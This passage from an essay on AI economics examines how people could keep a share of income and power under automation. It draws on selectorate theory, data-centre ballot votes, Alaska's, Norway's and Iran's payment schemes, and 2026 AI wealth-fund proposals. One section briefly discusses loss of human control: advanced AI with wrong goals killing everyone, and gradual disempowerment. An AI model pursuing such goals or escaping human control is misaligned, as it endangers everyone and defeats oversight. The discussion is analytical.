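The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed selectorate theory, which explains what rulers do in terms of whose support they need to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs, such as a few generals in a military dictatorship or roughly half of the voters in a democracy. Rulers want to stay in power, so they spend money in whatever way keeps the coalition loyal at the lowest cost.

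Suppose a ruler of 1,000 adults has 500 to spend. The ruler can divide the money among the coalition as cash or build clinics worth 5 to every person in the country.

| Size of the winning coalition | Cash for each supporter | Value of the clinics to each supporter | What the ruler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5 | Pays cash |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 501 | About 1 | 5 | Builds clinics |

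The ruler in the last row spends the money on clinics because that is the better way to satisfy 501 supporters, not because this ruler is kinder than the one in the first row. The other 499 people benefit because nobody keeps them out of the clinics.

Automation changes where the 500 comes from, but not the numbers themselves. In an economy that runs on human work, a dictator with ten supporters has to keep the other 990 people fed and reasonably healthy, or there will soon be less than 500 to spend. If machines produce the 500, the dictator can spend it whatever happens to those people. Automation could also make the coalition smaller. A dictator today needs soldiers, police officers and tax officials to carry out orders, and must keep enough of them satisfied. If machines did those jobs, a dictator might need only the few people who could change the machines' instructions.

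Selectorate theory predicts that a country that still holds fair elections would provide quite well for its people. Candidates would need the votes of people who live on the universal income, and could not win by promising to abolish it. But cash is easier to withhold from particular people than a clinic is. A candidate who needs 501 votes out of 1,000 could promise 501 people about twice what each would get from an equal split, and promise the rest nothing. The theory gives no reason to expect equal payments, so a constitution would have to require them. Foreigners, who have no vote, would be even less likely to receive payments.

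Elections would therefore matter much more than they do now. In *Universal Basic Income in an AGI Future* (2025), the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen doubts that voters could use them well. He argues that if nobody works, AI will write and select all the news, and whoever controls it could mislead people and divide them until they could not agree on what to demand. This danger is serious if one group controls all the AI, but smaller if people can choose between rival systems or keep reporting the news themselves without pay.

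### Land, water and electricity

AI runs in data centres, and people without jobs may still have a legal right to block them. American voters used such rights on 3 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes as Democrats swept Texas* that the industry lost all but one of 41 local measures on data centres in ten states. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

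Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the ballot measures on data centers, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Their main concerns included electricity bills and pollution. Political groups funded by AI investors and executives spent millions on the elections but achieved little, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). None of the voters' power came from their jobs, so a town of pensioners could have done the same.

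This power could become considerable if whole states use it. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 45% of the data centre capacity planned in the United States is in states likely to restrict data centres. Gina Hinojosa, who won the election for governor of Texas, campaigned to halt construction until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Companies have a lot to lose from such delays, since five of the largest expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026, according to *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026).

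A town that can block construction could also allow it in return for cheaper electricity or a share of the profits. The local measures mostly restricted or banned construction, so they are better evidence that people can block AI companies than that they can obtain an income from them. So far, the public has tended to subsidise the companies instead. Ruddock reports that a Texas tax exemption for data centres will cost the state a projected $3.3 billion, and that the newly elected senator James Talarico wants to end it.

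People can also object in court. In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged the permits for wells that would supply water to Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building. According to Levy, the group argues that the state ignored its own rules on notifying the public. Anyone with legal standing can make such an argument, whether or not they have a job.

#### How easily a government could override consent

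The federal government may be able to overrule towns and states that ban data centres. Overcash (2026), in *How Trump can fight data center bans*, argues that President Trump already has the legal tools to do so. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is a precedent because it overrode some local zoning rules, as Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) notes. Federal politicians who worry about losing the AI race to other countries also have a reason to support data centres that their voters dislike.

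The government can also allow data centres on its own land. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management approved the first AI data centre on federal public land by amending an existing permit, without a public comment period or a new environmental review. Groetzinger (2026), in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, questions whether this was legal. Companies can also build in states with fewer restrictions, or abroad.

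Timing also limits this power. A company needs a town's permission to build a data centre, but once the centre is running, the town has much less to withhold. People therefore probably have the most leverage during the years of rapid construction, when most of them still have jobs. If they want a lasting claim on the income from AI, they would do better to demand it then, before they need it.

Companies would meanwhile gain bargaining power of their own. Carvalho expects that the largest AI companies could shut down a country's economy by cutting off a service it cannot run without, much as strikers once shut down a factory. A government that depended on one company's AI for its hospitals and army would find it hard to tax that company, even if voters wanted it to. The threat would be less effective if the government had several competing suppliers or ran its own systems.

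### If people lose control of AI

All of this assumes that people remain in charge of the machines, which Lermen considers unlikely. A system that could replace every worker, scientist, police officer and soldier could also kill everyone if it had the wrong goals, and he sees no credible plan for preventing this. He expects that humanity would probably not survive long enough to face mass unemployment.

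This objection gives a reason to worry about something else first, but it does not show that any step of the bargaining argument is wrong. *The benevolence of the butcher* sets the danger aside by assuming that AI stays at about the human level, where it can do people's jobs but cannot outwit all of humanity. Drago and Laine count loss of control among the catastrophes to prevent, but they also warn that governments might respond to the danger by putting AI into very few hands, which would make the intelligence curse more likely. The world could therefore avoid Lermen's catastrophe in a way that left most people without power.

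People could also lose control gradually. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not function without human participation, and that this reason weakens as AI replaces people in each of them. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. People who earn less, for example, have less political influence, so their government may do less to protect their incomes.

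Officials and owners could lose influence too. A minister who relies on AI to draft every law and predict its effects may have no way to judge the advice, and a competitor who follows such advice without checking it can act faster. Elections could continue and shareholders could keep their legal titles while voters and owners had little influence over what the machines did.

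## How national institutions decide who is paid

Several governments already receive large incomes that depend little on their people's work, and they have made very different choices about who benefits. None of them runs an automated economy, but each has had to decide who qualifies, how much they get and who may change the amount. A state with a large surplus from AI would have to make the same decisions.

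| Place | What people get | Who qualifies | What protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | A yearly cash dividend | Nearly all residents, including children | The constitution protects the fund but not the dividend |
| Norway | Public services and pensions | Mostly residents, whether or not they are citizens | A spending rule that the main parties accept |
| Iran | A monthly cash payment | At first, nearly all Iranians in the country | Nothing protected it from inflation |
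| Gulf monarchies | Services, housing, state jobs and occasional cash | Citizens | The rulers' need for citizens' loyalty |

### Alaska's protected fund and unprotected dividend

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but not spend it. An ordinary law created the dividend, which the constitution does not mention, and in 1982 the state paid each resident $1,000. Legislators had wanted to pay more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck that plan down, so all recipients get the same amount. To qualify, people must have lived in the state for a full calendar year and intend to stay, and some people with criminal convictions lose the payment.

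Alaska law set the total paid in dividends at roughly half of the Permanent Fund's average yearly earnings over five years. The state followed this formula until oil prices collapsed. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a large deficit, vetoed about half of the money, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. One serving and two former state senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the legislature must approve the money every year and that the governor may veto it. The state no longer follows the formula, although it is still law.

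Since 2018 another law has let the state withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value each year for both dividends and the general budget, so the dividend competes with schools and roads for money. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) gives $1,200 for 2026 and values the fund at $91 billion, or about $123,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 people. Five percent of that would be about $6,150 per person, of which Alaskans now receive around a fifth in cash.

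Alaskans noticed the cut to their dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% had opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. Governor Walker dropped his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising a full dividend. The legislature still refused to pay it, because Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax and would have had to introduce one or cut services much further.

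Cutting Alaska's dividend takes the same amount from every recipient. A cut of $1,000 per person costs a family of four 10% of its income if it earns $40,000, but 1% if it earns $400,000. Well-paid Alaskans have good reason to prefer a dividend cut to an income tax, even though they receive the dividend too. Universal eligibility made the cut unpopular, but it did not give Alaskans a common interest in an income tax. In an automated economy, the owners of capital would have the same preference and much more money at stake.

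### Norway's spending rule

Norway set up its oil fund in 1990. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and owns large parts of the industry. It pays the income from both into the fund, which invests only abroad. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) values the fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen.

Norway's fund makes no direct payments to citizens. Parliament transfers money from it to the ordinary budget, where it now covers about a quarter of government spending, including health care, schools and pensions. Under a 2001 rule, governments may on average spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, with more in recessions and less in booms. They set that return at 4% a year and lowered it to 3% in 2017. Three percent of the fund's current value is about $11,700 a year per citizen, nearly ten times Alaska's dividend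 for 2026.

The rule has no constitutional force, so governments could ignore it and a majority in parliament could abandon it at any time. It has lasted because the large parties accept it, including some that once opposed it. The Progress Party campaigned for years to spend more of the oil money, but it joined a coalition in 2013, and its finance minister later announced the lower limit of 3%.

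Norway's informal rule held while Alaska's statutory formula did not, partly because Norwegians pay high taxes on income and consumption, which gave their government other revenue when oil prices fell. Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980. But Norway also has about three times as much in its fund per person, and its politicians have never had to choose between a promised payment and the state's basic services, so it is unknown whether its rule would hold under that kind of pressure.

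Norway could also tax oil at 78% because companies cannot move an oil field, an advantage that a state taxing AI companies would lack.

### How Iran's payment lost its value

Iran used to share its oil wealth mainly by keeping fuel and bread cheap, which gave most to the households that used the most fuel. In December 2010 the government raised these prices sharply, at least quadrupling the price of petrol. In exchange it paid 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, for nearly every Iranian in the country, but nothing for Afghan refugees and other migrants.

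Iran's government showed that it could pay almost everyone in the country. Within months it had collected bank details for most households, and it deposited the first payments before the price rise so that people could see the money waiting in their accounts. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei calculated that the payments came to 29% of the median household's income, and they found no evidence that recipients as a group worked less. Their finding adds to the evidence from smaller cash trials in other countries because nearly everyone in Iran received the money at once.

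Iran's payments cost more than the price increases brought in, and the government borrowed from the central bank to cover the difference. This borrowing added to inflation, as did international sanctions. The payment was not indexed to inflation and stayed at 455,000 rials for more than a decade. At 20% inflation, a fixed sum loses half its value in less than four years, and Iranian inflation was often higher. By 2022 the payment had lost about nine tenths of its purchasing power. The government then introduced larger payments when it ended a subsidy for imported food, but excluded the richest tenth of households.

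Iranians reacted very differently to losses they could see at once. When the government raised petrol prices overnight in November 2019, protests spread across the country and security forces killed hundreds of people. The erosion of the cash payment had cost most households more by then, but it had happened gradually. A government that wants to reduce a universal income can therefore avoid much of the resistance by leaving the amount unchanged while prices rise.

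### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates pay no tax on their wages. Their governments give them free health care and education, cheap electricity and help with housing, and employ a large share of working citizens. Saudi Arabia offers a similar but less generous package to a much larger population. The rulers sometimes add cash. In January 2011, Kuwait's emir announced a grant of 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, for every citizen, along with more than a year of free basic food. As uprisings spread through the region that spring, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion for housing, jobs and higher pay.

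Most people in these countries receive little of this. Only about one in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are citizens, and about three in ten in Kuwait. Migrants do most of the work in private companies, usually on permits that depend on an employer. They pay for many services that citizens get free, and they can rarely become citizens however long they stay.

The Gulf economies could not function without migrants, while many citizens hold government jobs that the state created largely to employ them, yet citizens receive far more. This does not fit easily with the simplest version of the bargaining argument, in which people get what their work is worth to those in power. Legal status affects what people receive more than their usefulness as workers does, probably because rulers depend on citizens' loyalty and can deport migrants who protest. Full automation would not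 by itself remove citizens' legal status.

Rulers can change the terms by decree, however. In 2020, after oil prices fell, Saudi Arabia tripled its sales tax to 15% and stopped a monthly allowance of 1,000 riyals (about $270) for state employees. A ruler can also reduce the number of people who qualify. Since 2024, Kuwait has taken citizenship, and the entitlement to benefits that came with it, from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it by marriage. The emir suspended the elected parliament the same year. People could therefore lose a universal income reserved for citizens if the state revoked their citizenship.

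### The American proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed plan to give the public a share of the AI industry. His bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold half of its equity. Large companies that also do other business would first have to separate their AI business from the rest.

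The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, whatever the company's charter says. This would give it much more control than buying shares on the market. At Anthropic, market purchases would bring almost no control, because an independent trust elects most of the board and the founders' company has a majority in most other votes. A company would also owe the fund more shares whenever it issued new ones, so later investors could not dilute the public's stake. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a decision but would need at least one other shareholder to pass one.

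The fund would belong to the public as a whole, so it is a sovereign wealth fund rather than universal basic capital. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that 5% of the fund's value could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. This is about a thirteenth of what Altman's 2021 plan would have paid each adult. The bill also lists health care, education, housing and a healthy environment as uses for the same 5%, so a $1,000 payment would leave almost nothing for them.

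It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The fund cannot be forced to sell shares to make a payment, so it would have to rely largely on dividends from the companies. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and the companies would have to pay the same amount to the owners of the other half. The $700 billion total is well above the $420 billion that the largest American technology companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Companies that paid this much would probably have to build less. The fund could choose to sell some shares, but that would reduce the public's stake.

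#### Who would decide on the payments

Under the bill, the 5% is only "authorized to be appropriated", which in American law means that Congress would have to vote again before anyone received anything, and could choose a smaller amount. Alaskans lost half of their dividend in 2016 because it needed the same kind of approval. Congress avoided this problem with Social Security, the main American pension scheme, by providing the money through permanent law and letting pensions rise with prices without a new vote.

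Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint them for five years, with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for misconduct, neglect or inefficiency. No more than four could belong to one party. But the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would draw up all the lists of candidates, so a party that controlled both chambers and the presidency could choose all seven, including the three from outside the party. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or have worked for them in the previous two years, and they would have to publish their votes.

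The commission's goals would include worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment, as well as the companies' solvency. Its representatives on company boards could pursue these goals even if doing so reduced profits. That might make AI safer, but it could also reduce the dividends meant to support people.

Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, on 18 June, and the Senate sent it to committee the same day. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) records no further step. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, considered it unlikely to become law under Republican control. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

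Lack of public support is not the obstacle. Schena cites a June 2026 survey in which about seven in ten Americans said AI companies should have to transfer half of their stock to a public fund. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing in a survey, and they may feel differently once companies have campaigned against a specific bill.

#### Shares by agreement

President Trump prefers voluntary stakes in companies. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund within 90 days (Moran 2026, *Sen. Sanders Wants to Take 50% of AI Profits*), but Schena finds that the administration has made little progress with it. The administration has instead bought stakes in individual companies, including Intel and US Steel, in 30 deals worth $27 billion. Any income from these stakes goes to the government, and no rule reserves it for people who lose work or income to AI.

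In June 2026 Trump began to discuss government stakes in AI companies. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that supporters in the industry had in mind between 1% and 5%. A few weeks later OpenAI floated a 5% stake, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI hoped other laboratories would do the same, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining.

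No legal mechanism existed for a public stake in OpenAI when Stan (2026) reported on the idea in June, in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. At a valuation of $850 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion. If the government sold it and divided the money equally, each American would receive a single payment of about $125, or about $1,250 if OpenAI became ten times as valuable.

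A government that owns shares in AI companies also gains when it regulates them lightly. Axios made this point about decisions on whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model, and Zuckerman suspects that a fund might mainly protect the companies from regulation and competition. Sanders's plan carries the same danger, and its 50% stake would give the government ten times as much to lose from a fall in the share price. His bill at least instructs the fund to put safety above profit. A voluntary deal might not, because the companies would have to agree to that instruction.

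#### Accounts for children

The United States has enacted one small scheme that resembles universal basic capital. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into a "Trump Account" for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents sign up. Families can also open accounts for older children, but these don't receive the government's $1,000. Families, charities and governments may pay in, and the money must go into funds that track the American stock market, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025). Contributions began on 4 July 2026.

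According to the Congressional Research Service, eight large technology companies with significant AI businesses make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A child with $1,000 in a fund that tracks the index has more than $400 in those eight companies. The accounts show that Congress will give people shares when the cost is low and the recipients are children. But families can make ordinary contributions of up to $5,000 a year, and a child whose family can afford that will soon have far more than a child with only the government's $1,000.

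### Proposals in Britain and China

The British MP Liam Byrne wants the state to demand a share of AI profits in return for things the companies need. In *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), he proposes a permanent National AI Dividend Fund, which would receive part of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help a company make a profit. One thing AI companies need is a connection to the electricity grid. By July, 315 data centre projects had applied for one in Britain, and Byrne writes that companies such as Microsoft were being offered dates as late as 2033. A government could offer an earlier date in exchange for shares.

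Byrne proposes his fund partly because he thinks distrust could slow the use of AI, which he believes Britain needs for higher wages. In a May survey he cites, 65% of the public expected the benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected society to share them fairly. His fund is still a proposal, but Britain does have a £500 million state fund that invests in domestic AI companies, and he would expand that fund. Its capital is about £7 per resident, and its purpose is to build an industry rather than to pay people.

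A more complete plan appeared in China in July. In Yicai's *分配成为决定AI社会走向的关键* (2026), a research group at the Pangoal Institution, a think tank, proposes making health care and education free or nearly free, and later extending this to housing, transport and access to information. Every citizen would also receive a regular cash dividend, financed by the returns of a public fund with stakes in AI companies, computing infrastructure, chips and energy. The fund would get its assets from windfall taxes, payment for the public's data, direct state investment, and advance promises by AI companies to give up part of any enormous profits.

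The group worries that payments would be cut, because governments tend to expand welfare in good times and cut the broadest programmes first when money is short. It expects a dividend from publicly owned assets to be safer than one from yearly taxes, because a cut would offend the whole population as owners instead of a minority on welfare. Alaska's dividend is difficult to reconcile with this theory, because politicians cut it in half even though it comes from a public fund and nearly everyone receives it.

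The think tank offered its plan for discussion, and the Chinese government has not adopted it. The state already owns part of the industry, though. The Congressional Research Service reports that government-backed funds have invested in Chinese AI companies for more than a decade, often with a say in the companies' decisions. But no rule entitles citizens to the income from these investments.

| Scheme | Status in late 2026 |
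|---|---|
| Sanders's 50% fund | In committee |
| American stakes in AI laboratories | Under discussion |
| Trump Accounts | Law, with contributions since July 2026 |
| Byrne's National AI Dividend Fund | A proposal by one MP |
| Britain's Sovereign AI fund | Operating, but pays no dividend |
| China's three-layer plan | A think tank's proposal |

The American discussion had changed little by the autumn. On 7 October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion. None of the three countries has enacted a regular payment to its people from AI profits.

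### The same surplus in three systems

Suppose the United States, a Nordic country and China each had an AI surplus of $10,000 per resident per year that the state could spend. The middle column of this table describes current practice, and the right-hand column is an inference from it.

| System | What it does now | What it would probably do with the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Pays pensions by permanent law, but leaves many other benefits to repeated votes | Modest cash payments and accounts, mainly for citizens |
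| Nordic | Provides services and pensions to residents, financed by high taxes | Better services and pensions, with little or no equal payment |
| China | Owns large companies and provides very unequal benefits | Investment and services first, with cash later and in unequal amounts |

The United States can send out money quickly. In 2021 Congress raised the tax credit for children to as much as $3,600 a year and paid half of it in monthly instalments. Child poverty fell to 5.2%, by the measure that counts such benefits. Congress then let the increase expire, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022. An AI dividend that depended on repeated votes could disappear in the same way. If Congress divided an AI surplus of $10,000 per person roughly as Alaska divides withdrawals from its Permanent Fund, each person would get about $2,000 in cash, and the other $8,000 would go into the budget.

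Even that much cash is uncertain. Alaska is unusual among American states with such funds in paying cash, while others mostly use theirs for services. The Texas fund gave schools nearly $5 billion for the 2026–27 school year, according to Sanders's bill, and New Mexico uses its funds to help pay for free childcare. An American surplus could also go largely to services, with big differences between states.

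A Nordic government would probably put the whole $10,000 into its budget and save part of it if the income looked temporary. People would benefit according to their needs. Parents of small children would gain from childcare and old people from nursing homes, while a healthy single adult without work might get little unless parliament raised unemployment benefits. Those benefits are now designed to support most people until they find another job, so under full automation even a Nordic government would have to create some kind of permanent income. It could administer one, since it already registers its residents and pays most of them at some time in their lives.

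Assuming an equal surplus makes most of the Nordic countries look better off than they would be. Sweden and Denmark rely heavily on taxes on work and consumption and have no fund like Norway's. Norway owns shares in thousands of companies worldwide, including the big American technology companies, so it would receive part of the profits of AI without taxing AI companies.

China's government could move fastest, since no opposition party can block it. It also has a precedent for using state ownership to support people. In 2017 it decided to transfer 10% of the shares in many state-owned companies to its social security funds, so that the dividends would help pay for pensions. A large flat payment to everyone seems less likely, since Xi Jinping warned in 2021 against "welfarism" that supports lazy people, though he might change his view if there were no jobs available.

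Treating people equally would be a bigger change for China than paying them more. Rural pensioners and others in the basic residents' scheme receive a little over 200 yuan (about $30) a month on average, while retired urban employees average more than 3,000. Access to many public services also depends on where a family is officially registered, which disadvantages rural migrants in the cities where they live. Without reform, an AI dividend that local governments paid through these channels would probably reproduce these gaps.

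Chinese citizens could not vote out a government that cut the dividend, but they would have some influence. In February 2023, retirees in Wuhan and Dalian protested in the streets after local governments reduced the monthly payments into their medical accounts. The authorities explained the reform and adjusted some details, but did not withdraw it.

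## People outside the countries that lead in AI

An AI fund set up by the United States or China would pay that country's own people and leave out the nearly four fifths of humanity who live elsewhere. AI could replace their work too, since a company in California can sell its software in Nairobi as easily as in Chicago. Kenyan voters, however, have no say over the company's profits. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) would like supporters of a universal basic income to take "universal" literally and include everyone in the world.

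### Why a national income stops at the border

Governments limit such payments to citizens or residents mainly because they answer to their own voters. A government that paid every newcomer would also attract people from poorer countries, which would give it a reason to admit fewer of them. Today employers who want migrant workers press governments to admit more, but they would no longer need those workers under full automation.

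It would also end the wages that migrants send home. The World Bank estimated that migrants sent about $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, nearly four times what donor governments gave in aid in 2025.

A poor country could set up its own universal income, but it would need something to tax. Most of the large AI companies and data centres are elsewhere, and even the machines inside the country may belong to foreigners. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, residents keep

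(1 − τ)(1 − ζ) × R

of the income from capital, where R is all the capital income that the country produces, τ is the tax rate on it, and ζ is the fraction of the capital that foreigners own. Income from AI software has a similar term.

Suppose the owner in the ten-person economy moves abroad after automation and leaves the machines running. Then ζ is 1, and 2,850 leaves the country every year. The nine people who stay have 15 each, so the Gini coefficient among them is zero. Growiec and colleagues note that foreign ownership can reduce inequality among residents, but only by making them poorer as a group.

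The state can still tax the machines before the income leaves the country. Bringing the nine back to 60 each would take 405, or 14% of the capital income, if the owner did not respond by building the next factory elsewhere. The state can do much less if the machines are abroad too and the nine buy services from them over the internet. A tax on those purchases would come mostly out of the 135 that the nine earn between them, unless the foreign company cut its prices to keep them as customers.

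### Development without cheap labour

Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to concentrate on growing rice. It turned to manufacturing instead, starting with goods that cheap labour could make, and used the money and experience to move on to more complex ones. Korinek and Stiglitz call such export-led growth the most successful development model ever. They expect AI to prevent countries that have not yet used this model from doing so, because machines may cost less than even very low-paid workers and companies may move production back to their home countries.

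One economic model shows how a whole country could lose from automation. World output is K^α × L^(1 − α), where K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. The poor country owns only labour. Automation raises α because machines take over some tasks. Suppose there are 3 units of capital for each unit of labour and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output grows by about 12%, but the wage and the poor country's income both fall by 7%. If there were 10 units of capital for each unit of labour, the same change in α would raise the wage by 5%.

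A government can tax the winners within its country to compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this between countries, and that governments would have little desire to create one. A crowded country that exports clothes and imports food could suffer severely, since wages there could fall below the cost of food.

The loss may not last, because higher profits encourage owners to build more machines. In the simplest version of the model, this eventually leaves workers better off than before. But if land and other natural resources are scarce, their owners can take all the long-run gains and workers can stay poorer.

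Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion about relative incomes. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import existing equipment and have underused workers operate it. If the equipment needs no workers, this advantage disappears, and each country's income per person stays roughly proportional to the capital it started with.

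A country with a fiftieth of American capital per person would then still have about a fiftieth of American income per person, but it could become much richer than it was. If capital in both countries grew at 18% a year, the poorer one would be 27 times as rich after 20 years as it was at the start. Its people would gain this much only if they owned the capital and earned the same return as Americans, and people who own only their labour would have nothing to invest.

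Natural resources could help some countries. Trammell and Patel note that American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil. But resources provide only a small share of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

According to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), a White House study in January also argued that AI could widen the gap between countries, creating a second "Great Divergence" like the one that followed the industrial revolution. The study highlighted what the administration was doing to win the AI race, and a government trying to win that race has little reason to help other countries catch up.

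### What cheap AI could offer

Poorer countries may have more time to prepare. The share of jobs that generative AI could automate is over three times higher in rich countries than in poorer ones, according to World Bank findings that Roy (2026) reports in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*. But this comparison probably understates the danger to exporters. A garment worker in Bangladesh could lose her job to a robot that makes shirts in Ohio, even if no factory in Bangladesh ever automates.

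AI could also provide services that poor countries lack. Korinek and Stiglitz expect large gains in farming from advice tailored to local soil, crops and weather, and they see uses in health care and education. The World Bank says countries need electricity, internet access and skills to benefit. In *The Case for a Global Push on Pro-Development AI*, Klinova wants developers to design systems around the needs of lower-income countries and build them with the people who will use them, alongside efforts to share the money.

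Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make such services cheaper still. A hospital in Ghana can use one without paying its developer, so no income from the software leaves the country. Open-weight models also weaken Korinek and Stiglitz's 2021 argument that poor countries would struggle to catch up because private companies keep most knowledge about AI to themselves. But the hospital still needs computers to run the model, and if it rents them from a foreign data centre, the rent goes abroad. In Growiec and colleagues' economic model, the income from full automation ends up with the owners of hardware, so free software would not change who receives most of it.

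Many people in poorer countries expect to benefit. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, in which 80% of respondents from sub-Saharan Africa thought the benefits of AI would probably reach their region, the highest share of any region. Two thirds of all respondents were under 35, and the researchers recruited only people with reliable internet access, so the survey is weak evidence of what the poorest people expect.

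Cheap AI services are most valuable to people who still have something to sell. For example, better advice could help a farmer who owns land grow more, but a call-centre worker with access to the same advice could lose their job to AI, and with it the income they need to pay for the phone they use to get that advice.

### How rich the donors would have to become

If poor countries cannot earn or tax enough, rich people elsewhere could give them money. Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, has calculated how much richer American billionaires would have to become before 1% of their wealth could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth.

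For 8 billion people, that comes to $4,000 trillion, so the billionaires would need $400,000 trillion in total. Laine says their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow about 65,000-fold. This implies that they own about $6 trillion now, and that 1% of it would give everyone a little under $8. A payment of $1,000 each would take only seven doublings.

| Yearly growth of the billionaires' wealth | Years until 1% gives everyone $1,000 | Years until 1% gives everyone $500,000 |
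|---|---|---|
| 2% | 245 | 560 |
| 5% | 99 | 227 |
| 18% | 29 | 67 |
| 100% | 7 | 16 |

With explosive growth, a few donors could end material poverty everywhere at almost no cost to themselves. But if growth were 18% a year, most of today's adults would die before the larger payment arrived, unless medicine lengthened their lives.

The calculation also measures wealth by what it can buy for human needs. If share prices double but housing and farmland prices double too, wealth has not doubled by this measure. And the calculation assumes that the billionaires keep their fortunes, that enough of them care about foreigners, and that no government stops the money from crossing borders.

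Even at today's level, 1% of American billionaires' wealth would be about $61 billion. According to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, aid from its main group of donor governments fell from $215.1 billion in 2024 to $174.3 billion in 2025. The $61 billion would have more than covered the drop, so the money to prevent it existed, as it did for hunger in the United States.

Foreign aid from donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms, the largest fall since records began, and the OECD expects a further fall of 5.8% in 2026. American aid fell by 56.9%, and DW reports that the United States now gives less, relative to its economy, than any of the other 33 donor countries. Aid also fell from 0.34% to 0.26% of the donors' combined national income, so they did not cut it because they had become poorer. Norway gave 1.03%, so countries can give much more, but only four met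 the United Nations target of 0.7%.

Donors also favour countries that matter to their own security. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, including money from European Union institutions. That is more than donor governments gave directly to all of sub-Saharan Africa.

Lermen contrasts Musk's promise of a "universal high income" with one of his first moves while working for the American government in 2025, which was to cut funding for foreign aid, including PEPFAR, the programme that pays for HIV treatment abroad. Lermen cites a projection of about 600,000 deaths from the cuts, two thirds of them among children, and notes that the government later reversed some of the cuts. The episode does not show what Musk or anyone else would do with 65,000 times as much money, but it is a reason not to assume that people who promise abundance for everyone will pay for it abroad.

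### Who has agreed to share

Several proposals would make sharing across borders more dependable than charity. They differ in whose agreement they need.

| Proposal | Who would have to agree | Commitments by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Each AI company | No known signatory |
| Coordinated capital tax | Nearly every country that could attract capital | A minimum corporate tax with an exemption for American companies |
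| Global dividend | Governments or companies that would pay for it | Proposals and research |
| Shares held across borders | The buyer, and the country whose law protects the shares | Some state funds hold them, mostly those of rich countries |

#### The Windfall Clause

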